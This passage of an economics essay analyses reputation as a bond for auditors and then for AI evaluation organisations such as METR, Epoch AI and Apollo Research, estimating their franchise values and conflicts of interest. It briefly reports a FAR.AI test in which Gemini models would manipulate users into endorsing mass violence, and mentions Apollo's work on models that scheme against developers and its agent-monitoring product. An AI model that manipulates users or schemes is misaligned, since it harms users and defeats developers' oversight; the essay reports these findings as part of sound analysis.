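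The second effect appears when even good work fails half the time and bad work always fails. The worker who takes over can see what the previous one did and can report it at some personal cost. If customers who don't know the workers' names see a failure and no dismissal, they suspect that the culprit is still on the job, since nobody reports themselves. If corruptible workers always cheat on the first job, the newcomer's reputation falls to 72%. Reporting the culprit leads to a visible dismissal, which proves that someone new has taken over and restores the reputation to 80%. That gain is worth 6% of the full fee to the newcomer. A newcomer whose name customers know has a reputation of 80% anyway, and so gains nothing by reporting.

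The full model, in the later version by Basu and Shekhar (2021), adds a client who can put pressure on the auditor and lets partners share in the fees their colleagues earn. Sharing fees still doesn't give a named partner a reason to report wrongdoing. If investors expect partners to report it, they will take silence to mean that the earlier auditor made an honest mistake, so the new partner loses nothing by staying silent.

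In this model, naming the partner can make audits worse if reporting is somewhat burdensome for colleagues, but not so burdensome that nobody would ever do it. If reporting is no burden, naming always makes audits better. The risk is greatest for medium-sized clients. A very large client can force a corruptible partner to give way under either rule, and when the client is small, colleagues have too little to gain from reporting.

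The model shows only that naming could do harm under these conditions. It also assumes that investors always learn the client's true condition at the end of each period and notice when the firm fires someone. In practice, they often learn neither. An anonymous partner then has less reason to clear their name, so a naming rule may have less monitoring to eliminate. But Basu and Shekhar cite a model by Lee and Levine in which naming does harm in another way, by giving the firm less reason to pay for expensive internal checks.

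Basu and Shekhar suggest several remedies, including higher audit fees and a reward for the colleague who reports. They also recommend that partners' pay depend mostly on the audits they lead or review, and less on the rest of the firm's income. In their model, the client's pressure does not depend on how the firm divides its fees. But if the pressure is a threat to leave, as in the table above, this pay arrangement could backfire, because tying the partner's pay to that client makes the threat stronger. Pay based on the whole firm's profits makes the threat weaker, which was one explanation for the better audits at profitable British firms.

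### What happened when regulators required names

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, first proposed in 2009 that engagement partners sign their reports. Large audit firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and would face more lawsuits. Under the eventual compromise, the partner still signs only the firm's name, but the firm names the partner on a separate form on the regulator's website. This applies to reports issued since 31 January 2017, and the firm has up to 35 days to file the form after the report first appears in an official filing.

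Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in another paper called *What's in a Name?*, studied companies whose audit reports appeared in the first five months of the rule. Several measures of audit quality had improved since the year before, and fees had risen. But audits might have been changing anyway, so the researchers compared these companies with ones that had already been naming their audit partners at shareholder meetings and, separately, with ones that had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect.

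The improvement mostly disappeared. On eight of nine measures of quality, the change did not differ significantly from the change in the comparison groups. Companies did become quicker to recognise bad news in their profits, but one significant result out of nine could easily be chance. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other comparison group.

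This is good evidence that the rule had no large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about reputation, because a partner's record takes years to build and a bad audit from early 2017 might not have been discovered until much later. The results rule out only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, so a modest improvement remains possible.

Results from other countries are mixed. Basu and Shekhar cite Carcello and Li, who found better audits and higher fees after British partners had to start signing their reports, and Blay and colleagues, who found no improvement in the Netherlands. Basu and Shekhar also cite British evidence of weaker monitoring among colleagues. The higher British fees could have paid for extra work by nervous partners or made up for the lost monitoring. The British result may not apply to the United States, where partners are named in a form on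 a website, because a signature may affect a partner more.

### Does a bad audit follow the partner?

Knowing the partner's name is useful only if partners differ. Francis reports a British study, by Cameran, Campa and Francis, that compared how much of the variation in clients' unexplained accruals, restatements and going-concern opinions the firm, the office and the partner each accounted for. Clients' own characteristics accounted for about two thirds of the explained variation, partners for around 25%, offices for 6% to 9%, and firms for only 1% to 4%. The gap between partners and firms may be exaggerated because there are many more partners than firms. But Francis had previously thought that differences between individuals hardly mattered, and he changed his mind because of these results.

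Investors appear to notice these differences where they can see the partners' names. According to a study of Taiwan by Aobdia and colleagues, which Basu and Shekhar cite, share prices responded more strongly to profits that a better partner had audited. Share prices also rose when a company replaced a weaker partner with a stronger one, and clients of better partners borrowed on better terms. So a partner's record can affect how much their work is worth to clients. The study does not show that a partner who fails one client loses others or earns less afterwards.

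The evidence on pay and promotion is even thinner. The Dutch survey shows which skills firms reward, but not how they treat a partner whose audit goes wrong. A firm might quietly move the partner to less important clients, or keep one who brings in a lot of business. Without evidence on this, it is hard to say how much a named partner stands to lose.

### The reputation of an office

A local office also seems to have its own reputation, separate from those of the firm and the partner. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks*, examined American offices of the six largest audit firms between 2001 and 2013. They found 257 cases in which an office gained one of the largest companies in an industry as a client and 237 in which it lost one.

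After a loss, the office's other clients in that industry were 66% more likely than usual to leave the following year. After a gain, companies in the industry were 68% more likely to join. If the loss meant an office was no longer the city's leading auditor for that industry, its fees for the remaining clients in the industry fell by about 10%. An office that gained the lead raised its fees by about as much. The researchers found no effect on the office's clients in other industries or on the firm's other offices.

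These clients were probably reacting to the office's reputation for expertise, because nobody had caught it doing bad work. They were leaving just as its audits were getting better, since the quality of clients' accounts improved at offices that had lost a major client and had staff to spare, and worsened at offices that had gained one.

This kind of herding could make it very expensive for an audit office to be strict with a large client, because other companies in the industry might leave too. Francis and colleagues found no sign of herding when the departing client seemed to be shopping for a more lenient opinion, which is encouraging. But those cases and auditors' resignations together made up only about a tenth of the major changes, too few to rule out herding.

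A failed audit seems to be evidence about the quality of the office's other work. Francis summarises earlier work with Michas on offices where the securities regulator had taken action over an audit. Their other audits also tended to be poor, for up to five years. In the largest quarter of Big Four offices, however, a failure was more likely to be an isolated event. Clients therefore have a good reason to leave a small office after a scandal, even if the firm's national reputation recovers.

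### What a personal reputation needs to outlast the firm

The partner in the example gains $50,000 by giving way, after subtracting the lost share of the firm's profits. The risk of losing a personal reputation that would otherwise outlast the firm could outweigh this gain. If the partner also stood to lose premium earnings elsewhere, and the chance of exposure was 10%, those earnings would have to be worth at least $500,000 to offset the gain, but they may be worth nothing to a partner about to retire.

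Outsiders first have to know whose work it was. A name on the report helps, but an audit is a team effort, as audit firms point out, so the public may blame the wrong person or nobody in particular. If exposure damaged the partner's own reputation only half the time, the earnings at stake would have to be worth $1 million.

A personal reputation also works as a bond only if the person can take it to another employer. Auditors can sometimes do this, since Norwegian partners who moved to a Big Four firm often took their clients with them. Someone whose skills are useful to only one employer has no separate career to protect, and that would include AI evaluators with such skills.

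Finally, the next employer has to find out about the bad work and care about it. Tirole's model assumes either that nobody rehires a dismissed worker or that other firms cannot learn what the worker did. In the second case, the worker starts again with a clean record. Not every employer wants a strict auditor, either. Francis notes that some companies prefer an auditor with a reputation for allowing aggressive accounting, and an audit firm that serves them might see a history of giving way to clients as a recommendation.

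Mobility can also weaken monitoring within the firm. A partner who could leave with a good name and several loyal clients would lose less if the firm collapsed, and therefore has less reason to confront a colleague who is putting the firm at risk.

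## When does an owner gain by misusing a good name?

An owner gains by misusing a good name when exploiting it for a while earns more than maintaining it. Most of the calculations so far assumed that clients would discover careless work after only a year. Audit failures can take much longer to emerge, and in the meantime the firm can keep charging for care it no longer takes. Economists call this milking a reputation. An owner may also sell the name to somebody who will milk it, or hide an old mistake to protect the name.

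### Milking

The audit firm with 20 clients earns $2 million a year above its costs by working carefully. If it skimps on every audit, it saves another $8 million a year, so it earns $10 million a year until its clients notice and all leave. If they take three years to notice, those earnings are worth $24.9 million today at a discount rate of 10%. That is more than the firm's $20 million franchise, so a selfish owner will misuse the name. If clients noticed after one year, skimping would be worth only $9.1 million, and the owner would work carefully.

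The balance also depends on how patient the owner is, whether demand is falling, and how many clients would leave after a scandal:

| Situation | Careful work | Milking, if clients notice after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand, 10% discount rate | $20.0m | $9.1m | $17.4m | $24.9m |
| More patient owner (5%) | $40.0m | $9.5m | $18.6m | $27.2m |
| Less patient owner (20%) | $10.0m | $8.3m | $15.3m | $21.1m |
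| A tenth of clients leave each year anyway (10%) | $9.0m | $8.2m | $14.9m | $20.4m |
| Half the clients stay after the scandal (10%) | $20.0m | $18.2m | $25.6m | $32.4m |

The last row assumes that the firm works carefully for whoever stays.

If demand is steady, the owner gains by skimping when s × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) is greater than h, where s is the yearly saving from skimping, r is the discount rate, n is the number of years before clients notice, and h is the yearly income from careful work above cost. For the example firm, that happens once the delay exceeds about 4.6 years at a 5% discount rate, 2.3 years at 10%, or 1.2 years at 20%. To keep the owner honest through a three-year delay at 10%, the premium would have to rise from $100,000 per client to about $132,000.

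*Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), lists four factors that decide how well reputation works: how quickly buyers learn, how patient the seller is, how sensitive demand is, and how uncertain buyers are about the seller. Buyers who are sure that a firm is good may blame its first few failures on bad luck, which gives the owner more time to profit from misusing the name.

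Clients do not always leave an auditor after a scandal. CUHK Business School in Hong Kong describes research on how companies compensate for having an auditor with a damaged reputation. It also notes that regulators have severely sanctioned each of the Big Four in at least one country in recent years. A client that can reassure its investors in another way has less reason to bear the cost of changing auditor.

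An owner who has started milking a firm's reputation has little reason to stop. After one careless year, the bad audits already exist and will come to light whether or not the firm improves. If every client is going to leave two years later anyway, the owner can earn $2 million a year until then by working carefully or $10 million by continuing to skimp. The threat of losing the franchise therefore deters owners mainly before they start cheating.

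A real firm would struggle to skimp on all 20 audits for three years. Its staff would notice, regulators might inspect the files, and one client's collapse could expose the poor work early. More plausibly, the firm would cut a few hours from each audit every year and replace experienced staff with cheaper ones. That saves less money but is much harder to detect.

### A name that can be sold

An owner who is about to retire seems to have every reason to milk the firm's reputation. If the example firm will close in a year, careful work earns the owner $2 million and skimping earns $10 million, and what clients think afterwards doesn't affect the owner. Reputation fails to deter cheating when there is no future business to lose, which is known as the last-period problem.

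Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, offered a solution. A firm's name can outlast its owner, so a departing owner can sell it if it is still good. Suppose the owner can sell the firm for $20 million at the end of the year. Careful work then brings in $22 million, including the sale. Skimping brings in $10 million if the careless work is discovered before the sale, because nobody will pay for a ruined name.

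In a simple version of Kreps's model, each seller works for one period. The seller buys a name for a price p and serves a customer who trusts the name. Honest work earns 1 and cheating earns 2. An honest seller then resells the name for p, but a cheat's name becomes worthless. An honest seller therefore ends up with −p + 1 + p, or 1, and a cheat with 2 − p. So the seller stays honest if p is more than the extra profit from cheating, which is 1.

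Customers in this model can know about the sale. They look only at the record attached to the name, and a new owner gives them no reason to leave because all owners have the same abilities and motives. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, object that the model has other equilibria in which the name is worth nothing. If customers expect every owner to cheat, they won't pay extra for the name, so owners have no reason to protect it. Hakenes and Peitz make the same criticism of the models by Klein and Leffler and by Shapiro.

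For auditors, timing is a more practical problem. If careless work takes three years to be discovered, the retiring owner can skimp for the last year, sell the firm for $20 million and leave with $30 million instead of $22 million. The buyer can inspect the audit files before paying, which the clients' investors cannot do, and can hold back part of the price. Ignoring interest, holding back a little over $8 million until the last audits have proved sound would make careful work more profitable for the owner, as long as the buyer was certain to discover any problem by then.

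Filipovich (2000) was more sceptical. In several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and a finite number of overlapping generations, trade in names did not improve the quality of what people bought and could make the results worse.

Many nonprofits also cannot use Kreps's solution. A charity has no shares to sell, so its departing founders have no resale price to protect unless the charity changes its legal form, as the AI evaluator Apollo Research did. But the founders also cannot keep the money the charity saves by skimping.

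### Who buys a good name?

When some owners are more able than others, it matters who buys a name. *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (Tadelis 1999) studies a market in which customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands. Names always sell in this market, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy the good ones. Hakenes and Peitz explain that bad owners are particularly interested in buying a reputation because, unlike good owners, they cannot build one through their own work.

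Tadelis later applied the idea to effort. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, owners near retirement work as hard as young ones because they expect to sell the name. If sales become public, however, this market can collapse, and owners then lose that incentive. Keeping sales secret therefore gives departing owners a reason to stay careful, but it can also allow a bad successor to inherit the trust attached to the name.

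In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (working paper 2000, journal article 2001), Mailath and Samuelson asked which names different owners prefer. Customers in their model cannot see a change of owner either, and see only imperfect evidence of how hard a firm works. Only competent firms can choose to work hard. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average name and improve it. Inept newcomers prefer either a very good name, which they run down, or a poor one.

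Suppose customers think there is a 50% chance that a firm is competent, and a good result is three times as likely from a competent firm as from an inept one. One good result raises their estimate to 75%. An estimate of 95% would rise only to about 98%, so a competent owner can add much more to an average name than to an excellent one. If a bad result is three times as likely from an inept firm, it lowers an estimate of 50% to 25%, but an estimate of 95% only to about 86%, so an inept owner can profit from an excellent name for quite some time.

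Hakenes and Peitz studied changes of ownership that customers can see, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their main example is a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Patients know that the doctor is new, but not whether the doctor is any good. Privately insured patients are worth more to a practice because doctors can charge them higher fees, and they are more likely to leave. Hakenes and Peitz cite a guide for doctors that put the average share who switch after a change of owner at 30%.

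In their model, patients discover a doctor's quality after one treatment. A bad doctor who buys a practice with many privately insured patients soon loses a lot of them, whereas a good doctor keeps them. Good doctors will therefore pay more for such a practice, and patients can safely stay when they see that somebody has bought it. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also found that customers may keep trusting a name after they see it sold, and that competent firms can distinguish themselves in such a market.

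An audit is much harder to judge than a doctor's treatment in this model, and slow discovery could reverse the result. The milking table gives rough maximum bids for the example firm. If clients notice careless work after a year, an owner who plans to work carefully can pay up to $20 million, while one who plans to milk the name can pay only $9.1 million. If clients take three years to notice, the milker can pay up to $24.9 million and will win the auction, unless the sale itself makes clients suspicious.

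### Hiding an old mistake

An owner who does not want to exploit or sell a good name may still misuse it to avoid admitting an error. In the two-period model of *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, the audit market judges an auditor while the auditor is dealing with a company's manager. A calculating manager can use the auditor's concern for its reputation to draw it further into misreporting.

A simplified example, with numbers that are not the paper's, shows the logic. Suppose an auditor discovers in the second year that a client overstated its profit in the first year, in accounts the auditor approved. Reporting the problem would reveal that the auditor had missed it, and would cost the auditor 30% of its franchise value. If the auditor keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing the whole franchise. Knowingly signing false accounts also has an expected cost of $1 million in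 fines and troubled consciences, whatever the auditor's size.

| Franchise value | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| $4m | $1.2m | $1.4m |
| $20m | $6m | $3m |

The firm with the smaller bond reports the error, and the firm with the larger bond hides it. This happens because an auditor loses franchise value if it admits an error as well as if it is caught hiding one. Both losses are larger for a larger franchise, but reporting costs 30% of the franchise for certain, while silence costs 10% on average. If the chance of exposure were 40%, both firms would report.

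By the third year, the auditor has knowingly approved false accounts. Confessing could cost it the entire $20 million, and staying silent for another year seems less risky by comparison. The manager knows this and can ask the auditor to accept a larger overstatement. A new auditor would have no past failure to hide, which is one argument for changing auditors from time to time.

Confession can also help a reputation. *The Value of Confession* (Corona and Randhawa, 2018) studies companies that admit to oversights and bad decisions in their financial reports, for example by restating their profits. It accepts that a confession usually does immediate damage, but argues that companies may still confess to protect their reputation. If investors expect everyone to make some mistakes, an auditor that never admits to any may start to look suspicious. That would lower the cost of reporting in the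 table above. If the cost fell from 30% of the franchise to less than 10%, even the larger firm would report.

Concern for reputation can distort honest work even when there is no past mistake. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) starts from an earlier example by Ely and Välimäki and examines a wider class of such cases. In the example, dishonest car mechanics always recommend a new engine. An honest mechanic is therefore reluctant to recommend one even when the car needs it, and customers who realise this stop coming. An honest auditor who fears looking soft might similarly warn that healthy companies are about to fail.

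### Mergers and private equity

Audit firms change hands quite often, and their clients usually know about it. Simunic and Stein describe a 1983 study by Healy and Lys of two takeovers, Touche Ross's of J.K. Lasser and Ernst & Whinney's of S.D. Leidesdorf. Both buyers were among the eight largest audit firms at the time. Healy and Lys suggested that a merger might be the cheapest way for some clients to change the quality of their audits, while clients that did not want this would return to a smaller auditor.

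The clients that stayed differed from those that left in size and debt. Other characteristics that should have mattered, such as recent changes in how the companies financed themselves, made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that clients consider whether a new name suits them instead of just following their old auditor. It does not show that anyone misused a name, and the finding that audits improved when large firms took over smaller ones is evidence against milking in those cases.

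The question is sharper for private equity funds, which buy companies with investors' money and usually plan to sell them within several years. In *Financializing the Professions*, Abramova and Barrios (2025) collected data on more than 3,600 private equity deals in accounting between 1999 and 2024 and found a sharp increase after 2020. IFAC's *Audit quality considerations and implications* counts 46 firms with direct private equity investment that audit public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. Those firms have absorbed another 56 that also audited such entities. In *Firms balance independence vs. private equity funding*, Cohn (2026) reports that the number of interested investors was still growing in July 2026.

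The private equity firm Cinven took a 60% stake in Grant Thornton UK that valued the business at about £1.5 billion. The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton's UK boss defends private equity ownership* (2026) called it the biggest private equity investment in a British accounting firm. The valuation also covers tax and consulting work, and clients who might stay through a scandal, so it does not measure the firm's reputational bond as an auditor.

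American states generally require licensed accountants to own most of any firm that signs audit opinions, so investors usually buy the tax and consulting business. A separate firm owned by accountants signs the audits under the same name and rents staff and office systems from the investors' company. The accountants decide the audit opinion, but the investors own much of the name's value. Cohn (2026) reported in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that the American accountants' institute was considering in August 2026 how private equity affects its independence rules.

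Outside ownership could strengthen or weaken the bond. Malcolm Gomersall, who runs Grant Thornton UK, told The Irish Times that the new structure would improve audit quality because it brings more scrutiny. He has an interest in this view, but it has some logic. In the example of the partner with a 5% share, each colleague had only $50,000 at stake in stopping that partner from giving way to a client. An investor with 60% of the firm would have $600,000 at stake and would not have to confront a friend. But if each partner sold 60% of their shares, the one under pressure would be left with 2% of the firm. A bonus of just over $20,000 would then make giving way worthwhile, compared with $50,000 before.

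An impatient investor also puts less value on the example firm's future income. A fund that wants a return of 20% a year values that income half as much as partners who discount it at 10%. As Kreps argued, the fund has a reason to protect the name if it expects to resell the firm, but only from damage that would show before the sale. If careless work takes three years to surface, a fund that sells after five years could skimp for the last three and still get the full price from a buyer who did not look closely at the files.

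Accountancy Europe's *Beyond Private Equity* (2025) lists risks of outside ownership to audit quality, independence and governance, and opportunities for innovation, investment and growth. It is too early to say with confidence whether the risks or the opportunities matter more for audit quality, because most of the deals are recent and a company may not correct its accounts until years after a careless audit. By then, the private equity fund may have sold its stake in the audit firm.

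## What do AI evaluation organisations stand to lose?

A trusted audit firm has future fees to lose. Most AI evaluators rely mainly on donations and charge the companies they test little or nothing, so their bond has to consist of something other than fees. If they do bad work, they could lose donors, access to unreleased models, good staff and influence on policy.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's finances are the easiest to examine because American charities must disclose their tax filings. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, spent $8.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million. Donations provided 99.7% of its income and investments the rest, and it earned no fees. These figures probably understate METR's present size, because it has hired more people since 2024 and ProPublica had no filing for 2025 as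 of August 2026.

METR now earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models.

Other evaluators have quite different finances:

| Evaluator | Legal form | Income and reserves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | $13.6m income and $5.4m net assets in 2024 | Donors and a small EU contract; developers provide free model use |
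| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | $26.7m in larger donations from January to October 2026 | Mostly one grantmaker; also clients, including AI developers |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Over $30m in commitments during 2025 | Grantmakers and a fund backed by an industry association |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Seed investment of undisclosed size | Investors, customers and some philanthropy |
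| Goodfire | Commercial company | Reported takeover interest at over $5bn | Investors and customers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Public budget | Taxpayers |

Epoch AI studies AI progress and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in larger donations since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI also works for clients such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would, and spends any profit on its mission.

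Developers' money can also reach an evaluator indirectly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, backs that fund.

Anthropic also uses Accenture, a very large consulting firm, as an evaluator. In DeAngelo's terms, Accenture has far more collateral than METR, because it could lose clients who have nothing to do with AI after a scandal. But those clients might see no connection between a poor model evaluation and the consulting they buy, just as an audit firm's clients in one city may ignore a failure in another.

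### What takes the place of a price premium?

An honest seller in Klein and Leffler's model has a price premium to lose, and an auditor in DeAngelo's has the profit on its existing clients. METR, which relies on donors, has neither. If it kept taking in much more than it spent, donors would reasonably ask why it needed so much, so its long-run income above cost should be close to zero. But without donors it would have to close, which would be a loss to people who want the work done, even though none of them profits from it.

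Donors can stop giving fairly quickly, although an evaluator normally keeps the money it has already received. After an audit scandal, many clients decide separately whether to leave, whereas one grantmaker's decision would largely determine how much funding Epoch AI lost. A grantmaker with specialist staff may notice bad work sooner than a scattered public, but it may also forgive more easily, because it knows the people and has already invested in them.

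Developers control access to unreleased models and internal records. METR's *Progress Report* for its supporters, covering March to June 2026, opens with the models and non-public information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with METR. Donors are partly paying for what METR can do with that access, so a developer that withdrew access could also reduce METR's donations, even though developers pay METR nothing.

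Evaluation organisations can lose staff, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising somewhat limits its recruiting. METR's best-paid employee in 2024 earned about $244,000. Unlike the careful workers in Tirole's model, a METR researcher who could double their pay at a developer has no financial reason to fear dismissal. They probably stay because they value the work and the organisation's reputation, and a scandal would damage both.

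An evaluation organisation's influence depends on officials and developers taking its findings seriously, and that influence can attract money. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a FAR.AI test in which Google's Gemini models would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing direct requests to do so. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge cites this result to explain a $500,000 grant for further work by FAR.AI, meant to help make the EU's AI law enforceable.

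Donor funding gives METR one clear advantage over auditors, whose clients usually pay them. A developer can punish METR for being strict by cutting its access to models, but cannot directly cut its income. Donors who want to know about dangerous models have no reason to reward leniency, though those who give because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings. METR has nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from some of Anthropic's models was low.

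### How much is METR's reputation worth?

METR has no share price, so any estimate of its franchise value depends heavily on assumptions. Four simple calculations, with a discount rate of 10% where one is needed, give very different answers:

| Method | Main assumption | Franchise value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly surplus | METR would repeat 2024's surplus of $5.4m for ever, and would lose all of it after a scandal | $54m |
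| Donors' support | Donors would otherwise cover 2024's spending of $8.2m for five more years, and would all leave | $31m |
| Donors' support, partly at risk | The same, but donors who provide half the money would stay | $16m |
| Cost of rebuilding | Regaining trust would take three years of spending at 2024's level, ignoring interest | $25m |

The estimate of $54 million is the least credible. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for the organisation that October, more than METR's total income that year. The surplus was probably mostly money for later work, and there is little reason to expect it every year.

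The estimates based on donors' support count METR's entire budget, including avoidable costs such as wages, which do not belong in an audit firm's franchise value. Counting them makes sense for METR only if the people in charge regard the end of its work as a loss in itself. The estimate based on the cost of rebuilding uses Shapiro's idea that a reputation is worth what a newcomer would have to spend to earn it, but the three years it assumes is a guess.

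METR's reserves are not part of the bond, because it would still have the $5.4 million the day after a scandal. At its 2024 rate of spending, that money would have lasted about eight months. Reserves may even make an evaluator slightly more independent, since they let it survive for a while after offending a donor.

A range of $16 million to $31 million seems reasonable for METR's bond in 2024. That is small for a company, but much more than METR could save by skimping on an assessment. Suppose six people worked on its 11-week assessment of Anthropic, each at a cost of $250,000 a year. Their time would have cost about $320,000. Doing only half the work would have saved $160,000, and even a $16 million bond would deter that if the chance of discovery was at least 1%. If pay and other costs were twice as high, the chance would need to be at least 2%.

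Giving way to pressure from a developer is a greater danger, because the reward for it is continued access. Suppose access to each of four developers accounts for a quarter of METR's value to its donors. Under the condition for an auditor with several clients, a selfish METR would resist pressure from one developer only if the chance of exposure was at least 25%.

That calculation assumes that donors would value METR less after it lost a developer. They might admire it for leaving and give more. In that case, METR would lose very little by refusing, and a much smaller chance of exposure would be enough. Nobody knows how donors would react, because no evaluator has publicly broken with a leading developer and then worked without it for several years.

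### Nobody to pocket the savings

The usual theory of nonprofits gives another reason to expect less skimping. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits are useful where buyers cannot judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed people in a distant country cannot easily check that the food arrived. A nonprofit can earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute it to the people who control the organisation, so they have less reason to skimp on the food.

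Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer developed the argument in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). In their model, the head of a nonprofit can benefit from a surplus only through perks, such as a nicer office or an easier job, which are worth less to them than cash. They also dislike delivering worse quality than they promised. Because they gain less from cheating, that dislike has a greater effect on what they do.

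The bond condition shows how this works. Write G for the money saved by skimping, p for the detection probability and F for the franchise value. Suppose each dollar the organisation gains or loses is worth only d dollars to its managers, and they would give up b dollars of their own to avoid doing bad work. They do honest work if

dG ≤ p × dF + b, which is the same as G ≤ pF + b/d.

If b is zero, d makes no difference, because a wholly selfish manager at a nonprofit gains less from skimping but also loses less if the nonprofit collapses. The legal form matters when managers have at least some conscience, because a smaller d makes b/d larger.

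For example, an evaluator with a $20 million franchise could save $3 million by cutting corners, with a 10% chance of discovery and so an expected loss of $2 million. If its owners would pay $400,000 for a clear conscience, they would still cut corners, because $3 million is more than the combined $2.4 million. If the evaluator were instead a nonprofit whose managers valued each dollar of its money at 30 cents, cutting corners would be worth $900,000 to them and the expected loss would count as $600,000. Managers who valued a clear conscience at the same $400,000 as the owners would do the work properly, because the expected loss and their conscience would together count as $1 million.

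Nonprofit status protects against financial temptation, but evaluators face other kinds. The law does not stop a nonprofit's staff from enjoying access to a secret model, an invitation to advise a government or a friendly relationship with a famous laboratory. So nonprofit status probably does more to stop evaluators from skimping on work to save money than to stop them from giving way to laboratories in exchange for access.

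Apollo Research gave up much of this protection in January 2026. It tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders that is also committed to a public purpose. It expected demand for its work to grow and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, though philanthropy still funds its governance work and part of its research.

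The new company's owners can profit from cutting costs, but they would also lose money if its name became worthless, so both the temptation to cut costs and the bond have grown. An outside firm valued the intellectual property that the company bought from the nonprofit, but Apollo did not publish the figure, which might have given a rough idea of what part of an evaluator's franchise is worth.

Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. If the board expands to six, it will have two such seats. Mission directors can object to a decision and draw attention to it, but the other directors could outvote them if they all disagreed.

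The conversion also brought in new customers. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo now sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents, and evaluations are now the second priority in its research on scheming. A security product depends on trust, so Watcher gives Apollo more to lose. But Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. Some of the companies it evaluates may therefore become its customers, a conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing their money.

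A commercial tester could gain far more from pleasing a developer than any fee. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and is also assessing OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The price presumably reflected Goodfire's technology and staff more than its reputation as a tester, and its refusal is some evidence of independence. But a company's owners can sell it to a developer they are assessing, which can't happen at a charity because it has no owners.

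### Stakes that the accounts leave out

Most people at these organisations probably care more about their mission and careers than about the present value of donations. Someone who took a lower salary to help prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to evaluate carefully. That motive could easily deter skimping better than the prospect of losing any sum in the table of estimates.

The same commitment can make it easier to justify giving way. An evaluator may sincerely believe that dropping one awkward sentence is worth it to keep the access it needs to find something much worse next year. As a mild example, METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the four companies' capabilities or safety in its *Frontier Risk Report*. This probably helped persuade the companies to take part, and none of them had the right to approve the final report. But many readers would have wanted a comparison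 of the companies' safety.

Scientists' careers depend on work published under their own names. METR named the three people who wrote its October review of Anthropic's risk report, so other researchers know whom to blame if it proves careless. The suggested citation for its larger assessment of Anthropic in November lists only METR. As with audit partners, naming individuals helps most when outsiders know who did which part of the work.

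Evaluators can easily take their skills to another employer, which makes their personal reputation more useful as a bond. But that employer may be an AI developer, and evaluators who hope to work for one have a reason not to offend it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors.

An evaluator needs a reputation for discretion as well as candour. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, under a policy that covers its funding, its relationships with AI companies and access to unreleased models. A developer would probably notice a serious leak and could end the evaluator's access at once, whereas no one might ever discover that a report was too lenient. Even an evaluator that means to be honest therefore faces a faster and more certain penalty for saying too much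 than for saying too little.

### What mistakes have cost so far

The best-known embarrassment for an AI evaluator involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in November 2024. Epoch AI did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to much of it. This became widely known in January 2025, after OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open.

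Epoch AI does not appear to have lost funding over the episode. In March 2025, it received $70,000 from Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving gave it another $8.5 million that April, about twice as much as the previous April, and $22.7 million in October 2026. Google DeepMind tested a mathematical assistant on FrontierMath in 2026, and OpenAI returned for two more FrontierMath projects, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. There is no public sign that staff left because of the episode.

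Some of the losses may be hidden. Coefficient Giving might have given even more without the controversy, and some mathematicians may have become less willing to contribute problems. Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, which is a burden, but a useful one. Donors may have forgiven the late disclosure because nobody had shown that the problems or scores were wrong, and they might react differently to a false result.

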